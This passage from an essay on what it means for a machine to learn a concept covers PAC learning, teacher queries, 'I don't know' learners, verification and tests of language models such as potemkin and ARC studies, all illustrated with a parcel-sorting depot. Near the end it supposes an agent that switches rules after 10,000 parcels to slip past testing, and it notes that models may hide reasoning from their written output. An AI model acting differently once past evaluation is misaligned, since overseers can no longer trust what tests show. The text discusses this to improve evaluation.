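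At the depot, an agent that considers only the four single-feature rules could make such an announcement once its examples had ruled out three of them. If the target is one of the four, the staff learn from the announcement that the agent's current hypothesis is exactly right; otherwise, the announcement may be false.

### Probably approximately correct

*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) describes Gold's definition as a popular formal model until Valiant's work in the 1980s. Valiant's model, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, does not require exactness or certainty, but it specifies how many examples are enough.

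*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) gives a version in which the hypothesis may wrongly include some instances and wrongly exclude others. An algorithm PAC learns a class of concepts if, for every target in the class, every distribution of instances, and every choice of tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it takes random labelled examples from the distribution and outputs a hypothesis that has an error of less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It must stop after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of features, the length of the target's description, 1/ε and 1/δ.

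The criterion makes two allowances for bad luck. The learner may get rare instances wrong because its sample may not include any. There is also a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative, in which case the hypothesis may be inaccurate overall.

Suppose the learner has a finite set of hypotheses, H, which includes the target, and outputs any hypothesis that fits all its examples. The number of examples it needs follows in three steps:

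1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. The chance that a given bad hypothesis fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits *m* independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

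A conjunction of the depot's four features can require, forbid or ignore each one, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules. Adding the rule that sends nothing to the padded belt makes 82. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 149 examples for this class and 282 if the agent considers all 65,536 functions. The second class is about 800 times as large, but its bound is less than twice as large because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size.

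The figure of 282 is consistent with the earlier finding that, without a restriction on the rules, labels don't help the agent with unlabelled kinds. After 282 random parcels, the kinds that the agent has never seen probably together make up no more than 5% of the traffic, so it can get all of them wrong and stay within the allowed error. A 16-line table that fills up as parcels arrive therefore meets the definition. If the staff could choose the parcels, 16 labels would complete the table.

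The sticker rule errs on 1 ordinary parcel in 1,000, so it passes even at ε = 0.01. The learner probably won't discover that the rule is wrong, because the chance that the two rules agree on all 149 ordinary parcels is 0.999¹⁴⁹, or about 86%. PAC learning guarantees only that the agent's hypothesis is probably close to the target on one mix of cases, and a rival concept can be that close.

Here, "every distribution" means that the method would work at any depot if it trained on that depot's parcels. If an agent trained at the first depot, the guarantee does not cover its performance at the second, where customers reuse their cartons.

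Having enough examples also doesn't mean that a learner can feasibly find a rule that fits them. Valiant argues from cryptography that some concepts are easy to apply but infeasible to learn from examples, provided that some codes are secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. An attacker couldn't feasibly work out such a code's encryption function from examples, or even approximate it, though anyone with the key can compute it easily.

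### Asking a teacher

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative example to turn up. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular instance falls under the concept. In an *equivalence query*, it submits a hypothesis, and the teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample, which is an instance on which the hypothesis and the target concept disagree. Unlike Gold's learner, which can keep revising its answer, this learner has to stop and output a single hypothesis with exactly the target's extension.

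If the agent submits "carries a warning sticker", the teacher must say no and might return the unmarked tumblers as a counterexample. The rarity of such parcels doesn't matter, because the teacher checks only whether the hypothesis covers the same parcels as the target concept.

An agent can also learn from very few equivalence queries. Suppose the agent keeps a list of the hypotheses still possible, and submits the rule that sends a kind of parcel to the padded belt whenever more than half of them would. Every counterexample proves at least half the list wrong, so the agent needs at most 6 queries for the 82 conjunctions and 16 for all 65,536 functions. This majority rule may not be on the list, so the method works only if the teacher will consider hypotheses outside the class. If the agent has to submit hypotheses from the class itself, some classes force it to try nearly all of them.

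Such a teacher is hard to find. A member of staff can check a rule against 16 kinds of parcel, but nobody can compare a classifier with *chair* over every possible picture. Angluin suggests replacing each query with random tests. The learner draws labelled examples and treats the first one its hypothesis gets wrong as the teacher's counterexample. If the hypothesis gets them all right, the learner treats the answer to the query as yes.

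The number of tests has to grow with each new hypothesis, because every submission is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. For the *i*th hypothesis, it is enough to use

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

The chance that a bad *i*th hypothesis passes is then at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is no more than δ/2ⁱ. Over any number of hypotheses, these chances add up to at most δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 74 tests, the second 88 and the third 102. If the learner used 74 tests for every hypothesis, one with an error of 5% would pass about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 such hypotheses passed would be about 90%.

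When random tests replace the equivalence query, a "yes" no longer guarantees that the learned rule is correct. A real equivalence query is sure to expose the sticker rule, but there is about a 93% chance that none of 74 ordinary parcels will distinguish it from the glass rule. With random tests, the criterion becomes PAC learning instead of exact identification, so the result again depends on how often each kind of parcel appears.

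### Learners that may say "I don't know"

All the learners so far must classify every unmarked tumbler, even one unlike any they have seen. Rivest and Sloan add "I don't know" as a third answer. They call a learning algorithm *reliable* if the program it outputs never misclassifies an instance. An algorithm whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require the algorithm to be *useful*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program answers "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of random instances.

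The usual method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the examples and answer only where they all agree. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a proof that this strategy is optimal. Suppose an agent considers the four single-feature rules and has seen one padded-belt parcel, which was light and domestic and had glass and a sticker. Only the glass and sticker rules fit that example. The agent will say yes to parcels that have both features, no to parcels that have neither, and "I don't know" to the eight kinds that have just one. Those eight kinds make up 1 in 1,000 parcels in ordinary traffic, so the agent rarely abstains. It still can't tell whether the concept is *contains glass* or *carries a warning sticker*, but it will ask someone before putting a parcel with only one of those features on a belt.

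Because their learner can decline to classify an example, Rivest and Sloan can teach it concepts that are too complicated to learn all at once. Their example is *dependent* in a simplified version of the US tax rules. A teacher first covers parts of the definition, such as "is my child or my parent", and then uses them to build the rest. The learner may not have learned the early parts exactly, so in later lessons it uses only examples on which all the definitions of those parts that still fit its earlier lessons agree. The finished program might be unable to classify some people, such as an orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter, but it would report this instead of guessing.

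*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that instances arrive at random and lets an opponent choose them one at a time. For each instance, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the right answer. A run fails if the learner gives even one inaccurate answer. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed bound.

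One of their examples shows why this matters for an agent whose choices affect what it sees. The agent travels repeatedly across a small network of roads, where the best route costs 12. It starts with a route that costs 13, fits a plausible formula to the roads it has used, and estimates that every other route costs 14, so it keeps taking the first route forever. An agent that kept track of what it didn't know would notice that its experience didn't constrain the cost of one road on the best route, and would try that road.

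Despite the framework's name, a learner can pass without generalising or being aware of anything. An agent that says "I don't know" to each new kind of parcel and then stores the answer will never make a mistake, and will say "I don't know" at most 16 times. Whether a person who knows something must also know that they know it is a separate question.

Memorising every answer becomes impractical when there are many possible inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present without a certain peacemaker. With 20 regulars, there are 1,048,576 possible groups to memorise but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Each time the learner says "I don't know" and then sees the outcome, it can rule out at least one pair.

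Allowing a learner one mistake can reduce how often it has to say "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* considers concepts that apply to exactly one instance. If only one of the 16 kinds of parcel belonged on the padded belt, a learner that could never be wrong might have to say "I don't know" 15 times, while one that always said no would make a single mistake and then know the answer. The paper also shows that allowing one mistake reduces the general bound on "I don't know" answers from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|), or from 379 to about 28 in the bar example. The depot should probably accept that trade if the mistake would only break a tumbler, but an agent that sorts explosives should not.

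All these guarantees assume that the target is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the staff's real rule were *contains glass and is not heavy*, an agent that considered only single features could rule out every feature except glass and then be confidently wrong about heavy parcels that contain glass.

### Checking a hypothesis from someone else

The depot might prefer to buy a sorting rule from a vendor it doesn't trust. If the rule is supposed to be nearly perfect, the staff can check it on random parcels they have labelled themselves. It is harder to check a vendor's claim that its rule gets 8% of parcels wrong but no rule of the same type does better. Checking the second part seems to require searching all the other rules of that type, which is most of the work of learning.

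Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues formalised this problem in 2021 as *PAC verification*. A verifier, who has few labelled examples, exchanges messages with a *prover*, who has more data or computing power. The verifier then accepts a hypothesis or rejects. An honest prover must be able to get the verifier to accept a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. A dishonest prover, however powerful, must have at most a probability δ of getting a hypothesis with a larger error accepted.

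*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows how a verifier can get trustworthy labels from an untrusted prover. The verifier sends a batch of cases that includes one whose label it already knows, without revealing which one. If the prover lies about one case in a batch of 10, the lie has a 90% chance of missing the known case and going undetected. If the prover lies about one case in each of 30 such batches, its chance of never being caught falls to about 4%. The method works only if the known case looks just like the others, which limits the kinds of question the verifier can ask.

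The method applies to concepts that depend on only *k* of an agent's *n* features, even when no one knows which *k*. The number of examples the verifier needs depends on *k* and the tolerance but not on *n*. If a scanner reported 10,000 features and only two of them mattered, the verifier would need no more examples than if the scanner reported only those two. This result assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which is far from true of ordinary parcels.

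*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a protocol that works for any distribution. The prover sends a rule and a full description of the traffic, including how often each kind of parcel occurs with each label. The verifier uses its own sample to check that the description is close enough to the real traffic that no rule in the class would have a noticeably different error on the two. If the description passes, the verifier can use it to work out whether the prover's rule is nearly the best, without labelling any more parcels.

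For some classes, verification takes much less data than learning. If a rule accepts parcels whose weight falls in any of *k* separate bands, the verifier's sample grows in proportion to √k, while the sample needed to learn the rule without help grows in proportion to *k*. Bun and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, when the protocol must work for every distribution, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Here *d* is the class's VC dimension, which measures the richness of the class by the largest number of instances that its rules can divide in every possible way.

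A successful check supports a claim about the rule, but not about how the vendor got it. The vendor may have learned the rule, copied it or been told it.

### Hard-coded answers

Valiant's requirement of a deduced program and Mitchell's requirement of improvement can each apply to one machine and one concept. The other definitions of learning here are useful only for judging a method across a class of concepts, because a method can meet them trivially for a single concept. A method that always outputs the glass rule identifies *contains glass* in the limit without one wrong guess, PAC learns it from no examples, and never needs to output "I don't know". Johnson found a well-known book on child development that wrongly suggests certain features might make a single language unlearnable in Gold's sense. Learnability in that sense is defined only for classes of languages, and if it were extended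 to single languages in the natural way, every language would be learnable, by a learner that always guesses that language.

A report that the depot's method "can learn *contains glass*" is uninformative unless it specifies what else the method could have learned. The staff could find out by training fresh copies of the agent on other targets, such as *is heavy* or *is going abroad and has no sticker*. If each copy ends up sorting by the rule its trainers applied, the method isn't just outputting a stored glass rule. It could still be choosing among a few stored rules, so the staff should pick the targets after the method is fixed, from a class so large that nobody could have stored a rule for every target in it.

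This trial doesn't show how the deployed agent got its rule, which an engineer could have typed in. To establish that the agent deduced the rule, the staff need a record of its training and evidence that nobody used the examples to encode the rule.

Most of these definitions also depend only on which instances a hypothesis picks out, so a rule that checks for glass and a 16-line table count equally if they pick out the same instances.

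| Criterion | What it demands | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deduced program | A recognising program that the learner worked out for itself | How to tell afterwards that nobody supplied it |
| Improvement with experience | A score that rises because of experience | How high the score must get |
| Identification in the limit | Finitely many wrong guesses, then the right one for ever | When the right guess comes, and any sign that it has |
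| Finite identification | One guess, correct and final | Any protection if the target is outside the class |
| PAC learning | Error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ | Rare cases, and other mixes of cases |
| Equivalence queries | Exactly the target's extension | Where to find a teacher who can compare whole concepts |
| Reliable and useful learning | No wrong answers, and few "I don't know"s on random cases | Any protection if the target is outside the class |
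| Knows what it knows | Accurate answers on any sequence of cases, with a limited number of "I don't know"s | Generalisation, since memorising can be enough |
| PAC verification | A hypothesis close to the best in its class, even from a dishonest source | Whether the source learned it |

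## Testing behaviour against the target

Once the staff have a written target and a tolerance, they can test an agent. The simplest test is to draw parcels at random from ordinary traffic, open each one to find the right answer, and compare that with the agent's choice. This test works however the agent got its rule, as long as the rule stays the same throughout and the agent hasn't already learned the answers for these parcels.

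### How many parcels to open

Suppose the staff will accept an error of at most 1%. If the agent's true error is greater than that, its chance of sorting one random parcel correctly is less than 0.99, and its chance of sorting *n* of them correctly is less than 0.99ⁿ. The staff want this chance to be no more than 5%, so they need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If an agent makes no mistakes on 299 random parcels, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 1%. This means that an agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good, because if a vendor sends the depot only bad agents, every agent that passes will be bad.

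For small tolerances the number is roughly 3/ε. To claim that the agent errs on at most 1 parcel in 10,000, the staff would therefore need 29,956 parcels without a mistake. They can also allow one mistake, but they then need 473 parcels to be 95% confident that the error is at most 1%. They have to choose that version of the test before they start.

Testing a rule takes fewer parcels than learning one. With ε = δ = 0.05, the PAC calculation required 149 parcels for learning because any of 82 rules might have fitted them by luck. Testing one finished rule at the same settings requires only 59.

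A language model's training text may contain the test questions and their answers, so it is hard to be sure that the test cases are new to the model. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*.

An agent that reads stickers and ignores glass errs on 1 ordinary parcel in 1,000, so it has about a 74% chance (0.999²⁹⁹) of passing the 299-parcel test. Its error rate is below 1%, but passing doesn't show that it sorts by glass. The staff would need to test 2,995 random parcels to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, but a single unmarked box of tumblers would be enough to reveal the problem.

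### Minimal pairs and unfamiliar traffic

A *minimal pair* is two cases that differ only in the feature that decides whether the target concept applies. For *contains glass*, one pair is two light domestic parcels without stickers, one with glass and one without. The 16 kinds of parcel form eight pairs, one for each combination of sticker, weight and destination.

The agent should get credit for a pair only when it gets both halves right. The sticker-reading agent gives the same answer to both halves of every pair, so it scores 50% if the staff count single parcels and 0 out of 8 if they count pairs. An agent that follows the rule *contains glass and is not heavy* passes the four light pairs and fails the four heavy ones, so the staff also learn where to look for the fault.

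When there are too many cases to test them all, the tester has to decide which rivals matter. One way is to build a crude rival and keep the cases it gets wrong. *BLiMPPI* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that test polarity items, words like "ever", which fits in "nobody has ever been there" but not in "somebody has ever been there". The crude rival is a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. It gets 4,356 pairs in 33 languages wrong, and the benchmark reports accuracy on those separately. On the Czech pairs among these, twelve multilingual models averaged 85.7%, ranging from 68.8% for the smallest to 96.1% for the best, so they aren't relying only on the previous four words.

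A test also needs cases where the concept doesn't apply. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs flawed problems, which a model should reject, with valid twins. In one family of 20 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all the flawed problems and Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18, and neither flagged any of the valid ones. Without the valid twins, a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The wording of the prompt may matter too. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of the 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 with another, though a difference that small could be chance.

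People also fail minimal pairs. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday causal problems so that the right answer changed. People and language models did well when the right answer was that the soup gets warmer, but both did badly when the soup was on the table and the right answer was "colder". Presumably nobody would conclude that those people lacked the concept of cooling. Failing a pair is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept people have, unless people pass the same pair. It is still good evidence that the model will get similar cases wrong, which may be all that someone using the model cares about.

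Minimal pairs test only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Testing on different traffic can catch others, as long as the shortcut gives wrong answers there. Suppose 1 parcel in 10 at the second depot, where customers reuse cartons, has a sticker but no glass. A test on 29 random parcels would then have about a 95% chance of exposing the sticker-reading agent, even if nobody had suspected stickers. The staff should check that the target hasn't changed too. If the second depot counts porcelain as glass, an agent that followed the first depot's rule perfectly would still fail.

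Neither kind of test replaces the random sample. The sticker-reading agent gets all eight disputed kinds of parcel wrong, but that result doesn't predict how much will break at the first depot, because those kinds are rare there.

### An exam that works for people

Schools test students' understanding of a concept with a few questions, and this seems to work. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same method might work for people but fail for language models.

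"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant string of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains f* and the limited number of ways in which people can misunderstand the concept. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

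A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that the only human interpretation in F_h that agrees with the correct interpretation f* on all of S is f* itself. A person who gets every string in S right has therefore understood the concept. A language model may have a different set of possible interpretations, F_l. If it gets every string in S right but its interpretation isn't f*, it has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake Potemkin villages, and each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

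If new staff who misunderstand the instructions always sort by stickers, weight or destination instead of glass, then a light domestic parcel with glass and no sticker is a keystone set by itself, because only the glass rule sends it to the padded belt. But 32,768 of the 65,536 possible extensions include that parcel, so it is not enough for an agent that could have any of them. The only keystone set for that agent is all 16 kinds of parcel.

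Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if the interpretations open to a model are the same as those open to people (F_l = F_h). It would be enough for every interpretation open to a model to be open to people too. The researchers don't dispute that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on more questions like them, but they doubt the other conclusions people draw from exam results.

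To measure one kind of potemkin, they took the definition of a concept as its keystone and checked whether models that could define the concept could also use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model had to define the concept and then do three things with it:

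1. *Classify*: say whether an example is an instance. The examples included poems, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
2. *Generate*: produce an instance under constraints, such as one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
3. *Edit*: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

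The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of later questions that a model got wrong after a correct definition. Overall, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is scaled so that 1 means no better than chance. Guessing gets half of yes/no questions wrong, so the scaling doubles the error rate, and the models actually got about 27% of the classification answers wrong. The other two figures are unscaled.

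GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. To find out how common such conflicts were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classify what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. A consistent agent can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but failed 52% of the editing tasks, and the depot's sticker-reading agent never contradicts itself.

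The paper also tests models with an automatic procedure that needs no human labels. After a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its answers. In one example, a model that had correctly answered a question about second cousins wrote its own question about them, answered "third cousins", and marked that answer wrong. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which the paper reports as a scaled rate of 0.62. The paper calls this a lower bound because the procedure doesn't count mistakes that a model fails to catch. But some of the disagreements may have little to do with concepts. The models also had to write slightly wrong answers on purpose, and a model that accidentally wrote a right answer and then marked it right would count as having failed.

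### Whether the exam was fair

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. It also complains that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the rates makes them harder to read. (The post's corrected table halves all three columns, although the paper had doubled only the classification column.) Its author still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

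The objection about definitions seems right. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer it by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, and they report that models which passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions. They address whether people would fail the same tasks by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is persuasive, but the examples don't give a human error rate. For the psychological biases, three psychologists decided the right answer by majority vote, so some of the models' errors may be cases on which experts disagree. The study shows that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to how they would use the concept, but it doesn't show how much they differ from people in this respect.

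A model can also fail because the task demands something besides the concept. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models short lists of words and rules such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and penalised both missing and extra words. As models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48. The same models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a program, so someone who saw only their lists would have badly underestimated them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.26 between judging and listing without extended reasoning, and almost none with it.

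Newer models have superseded all seven models in the potemkin benchmark, which is a common problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models. On an index of general capability, the median paper tested models about 10 points below the best one then available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. They estimate that about half of the abstracts still state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Findings from older models may still hold for newer ones, but some do not. For example, several studies had argued that language models cannot plan, but *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) later found that the newest models outperformed a specialised planning program on a challenging set of problems.

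### Five ways to use one rule

The closest later measurement applies the potemkin idea to ARC-AGI-1, an older relative of the game-based ARC-AGI-3. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, kept the puzzles and added five other ways to use the rule:

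1. write a program that carries it out;
2. say which of five pairs of grids follow it, with all five answers right;
3. make up a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair that breaks it;
5. work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

One study tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 on 400 public puzzles, mostly with low reasoning effort. The models passed the standard test, producing the right grid, on 63–89% of puzzles, but passed all five other tests on only 21–58%. MiniMax beat Kimi on the standard test, 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi passed all five other tests almost twice as often.

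Part of the fall comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests, since one with an independent 90% chance on each would do so only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked how much the variety of tests added, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test once. GPT-5.4 failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each of the five tests once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single test five times. Varied tests exposed more failures, but most of those failures seem to be ordinary unreliability that repeating one test would also have revealed.

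When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got another answer about the rule wrong, that answer matched the program only 21.1% of the time. A low rate is expected, because an answer that breaks the true rule must contradict a program that states it. The more important result is that models often got the rule right in one answer and wrong in another.

Each model passed all five tests on only 1–8% of the 50 new puzzles. Several models had probably been trained on the public puzzles, so contamination may explain some of the difference. But the new puzzles were also harder, and the team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid. How often people would pass all five tests is unknown. The models predate the summer of 2026, so they don't include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

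The study also includes an example of an unfair shifted test. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. An existing program for generating more examples had extended the rule to grids of any width by dividing each grid into three regions. This extension fits the original examples, but a solver has no reason to guess it. When Beger and colleagues scored the models' programs on examples stretched in this way, accuracy fell to about 3%. A test outside the training distribution should use new cases that the learner could solve from what it has already seen.

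### Right answers from unintended rules

An agent can give the right answer by following a different concept from the target, and the answer alone won't show this. One remedy is to ask for the rule as well. This works best on puzzles built around known concepts, such as those in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The benchmark covers 16 concepts, including *inside and outside*, *same and different* and *count*, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. Its designers made the puzzles easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the winning program from a public ARC contest, and 25% for GPT-4.

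Two years later, the gap between people and models in correct answers had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles, with each colour written as a number. At medium effort, o3 answered 77.1% correctly, compared with 73% for people when only their first attempts counted.

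The models also had to state the rule they had used. The team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the examples. About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

Some unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. Renumbering the colours could distinguish the two rules without changing the pattern. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack, but Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would have worked on all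 of the puzzle's test grids, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it. A third puzzle had only two plausible answers, so a model could get it right half the time by guessing.

A critic could reply that these rules are "unintended" only by human standards, since the examples in a puzzle fit many rules and nothing makes the designers' rule the correct one. People also saw the grids as pictures, and might have used the numbers too if given them, though nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues agree that the unintended rules aren't incorrect, but they object to taking high scores on these puzzles as proof of humanlike abstraction. That seems fair. A model's rule doesn't matter if the claim is only that it can solve the puzzles, but it does if the claim is that the model has learned *bottom of a stack*, because the share of a box that a shape fills is then a rival concept,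 just as stickers are at the depot.

Scores can be too low as well as too high. When o3 was given pictures and could use Python, it produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often misread the size of the grid or misplaced objects, and these errors are weak evidence of whether it had the concept. Accepting grids in formats other than the one requested also raised one of Claude's text scores from 60.2% to 72.5%.

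A model's stated rule is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer. The rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, so they had some connection to the answers. But when the models did 48 test cases three times each, the rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only a little over half of the cases, so a single run can't establish which rule a model "has". The human figure is also uncertain, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of people's rules for right answers, and nobody had collected their rules for wrong ones.

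### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Three test grids are too few to show that a solver can reliably apply a puzzle's rule, and ten puzzles are few for testing a concept. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that can produce thousands of puzzles. It combines a layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action to perform on them. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it. Selecting the markers inside and colouring them green gives a puzzle about *inside and outside*. If the selector instead picks objects above a reference object, the puzzle is about *above and below*.

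The 1,600 new puzzles include 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. All were checked by hand, and the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous were corrected. An independent annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles.

The best of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. It solved 63.5% of the test grids and at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. The team left out the leading closed models to keep the results reproducible, so these figures don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

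If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It actually does so in 23.2%, which means that it gets the grids right consistently in some puzzles and rarely in others. Solving all ten is also a strict criterion, since a solver with an independent 90% chance on each grid would meet it only 35% of the time. People make mistakes too, and they would need to be tested on the same ten grids before anyone could call the model's inconsistency inhuman.

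Some puzzles might have been impossible to solve from their examples. Mondorf and colleagues found that for 68.9% of puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, so most of Qwen's failures weren't due to impossible puzzles. For the remaining puzzles, the evidence that they could be solved is the manual check.

Qwen scored 83.3% on *center* and 73.4% on *above and below*, but only 36.3% on *same and different* and 33.3% on *count*. The low score for counting may partly reflect the answer format, because the new puzzles show a count as stripes over the grid, while the original ConceptARC puzzles usually used separate bars. The language models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so contamination could explain some of the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

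VARC, a much smaller network that the team trained from scratch on these puzzles, did far better with more examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it solved 77.4% of the grids and completed 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models managed with three. At least for VARC, much of the inconsistency seems to have come from having too few examples to determine the rule.

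Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles the models represented similarly. They recorded Qwen's activations just after it had read the third example, averaged them over eight sets of examples for each puzzle, and compared the results between puzzles. They measured how often a puzzle's average was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

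In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, puzzles were grouped by the action they called for, such as recolouring or moving objects. Puzzles with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time at the peak, compared with 64.5% for puzzles with the same intended concept. Because the actions might have made the grids look alike, the team repeated the comparison using only visually similar puzzles, and the figure for actions fell to 71.6%. VARC's representations showed the same pattern more strongly, with 86.2% for actions and 70.8% for concepts.

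So a puzzle about moving objects *inside* a box may resemble one about moving objects *above* a line more than it resembles one about recolouring objects inside a box. This doesn't show that the model lacks *inside*. Sorting the puzzles by action is reasonable, and the 16 concepts are only how the benchmark's designers sorted them. The measure also compares whole patterns of activation, so it could miss a concept that affects only a small part of the pattern. A probe, a small classifier trained to find one concept in the activations, might still detect it. The team also didn't change any of these representations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may never use the grouping to solve the puzzles.

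## Examining the internal state

Two agents can agree on every case in a test and differ on a case outside it. If the scanner starts to report a fifth feature, such as porcelain, the depot agent that checks for glass and the one that uses a 16-line table will behave differently, because the table will have no lines for the 16 new kinds of parcel. A third agent might sort by glass for its first 10,000 parcels and by stickers after that. A test on 5,000 parcels would miss the switch, but anyone who could read the agent's program would find the counter that triggers it.

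A judge could ask the agent how it sorts examples, but its answer may be incomplete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. What such a model writes may therefore reveal less of what happens inside it.

### Reading a concept, then changing it

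The usual way to examine the agent's internal state is to train a probe to predict from its activations whether the parcel contains glass. On the ordinary mix of parcels, a probe that detected stickers instead of glass would be right 99.9% of the time, so the judge should train and test the probe on equal numbers of all 16 kinds of parcel.

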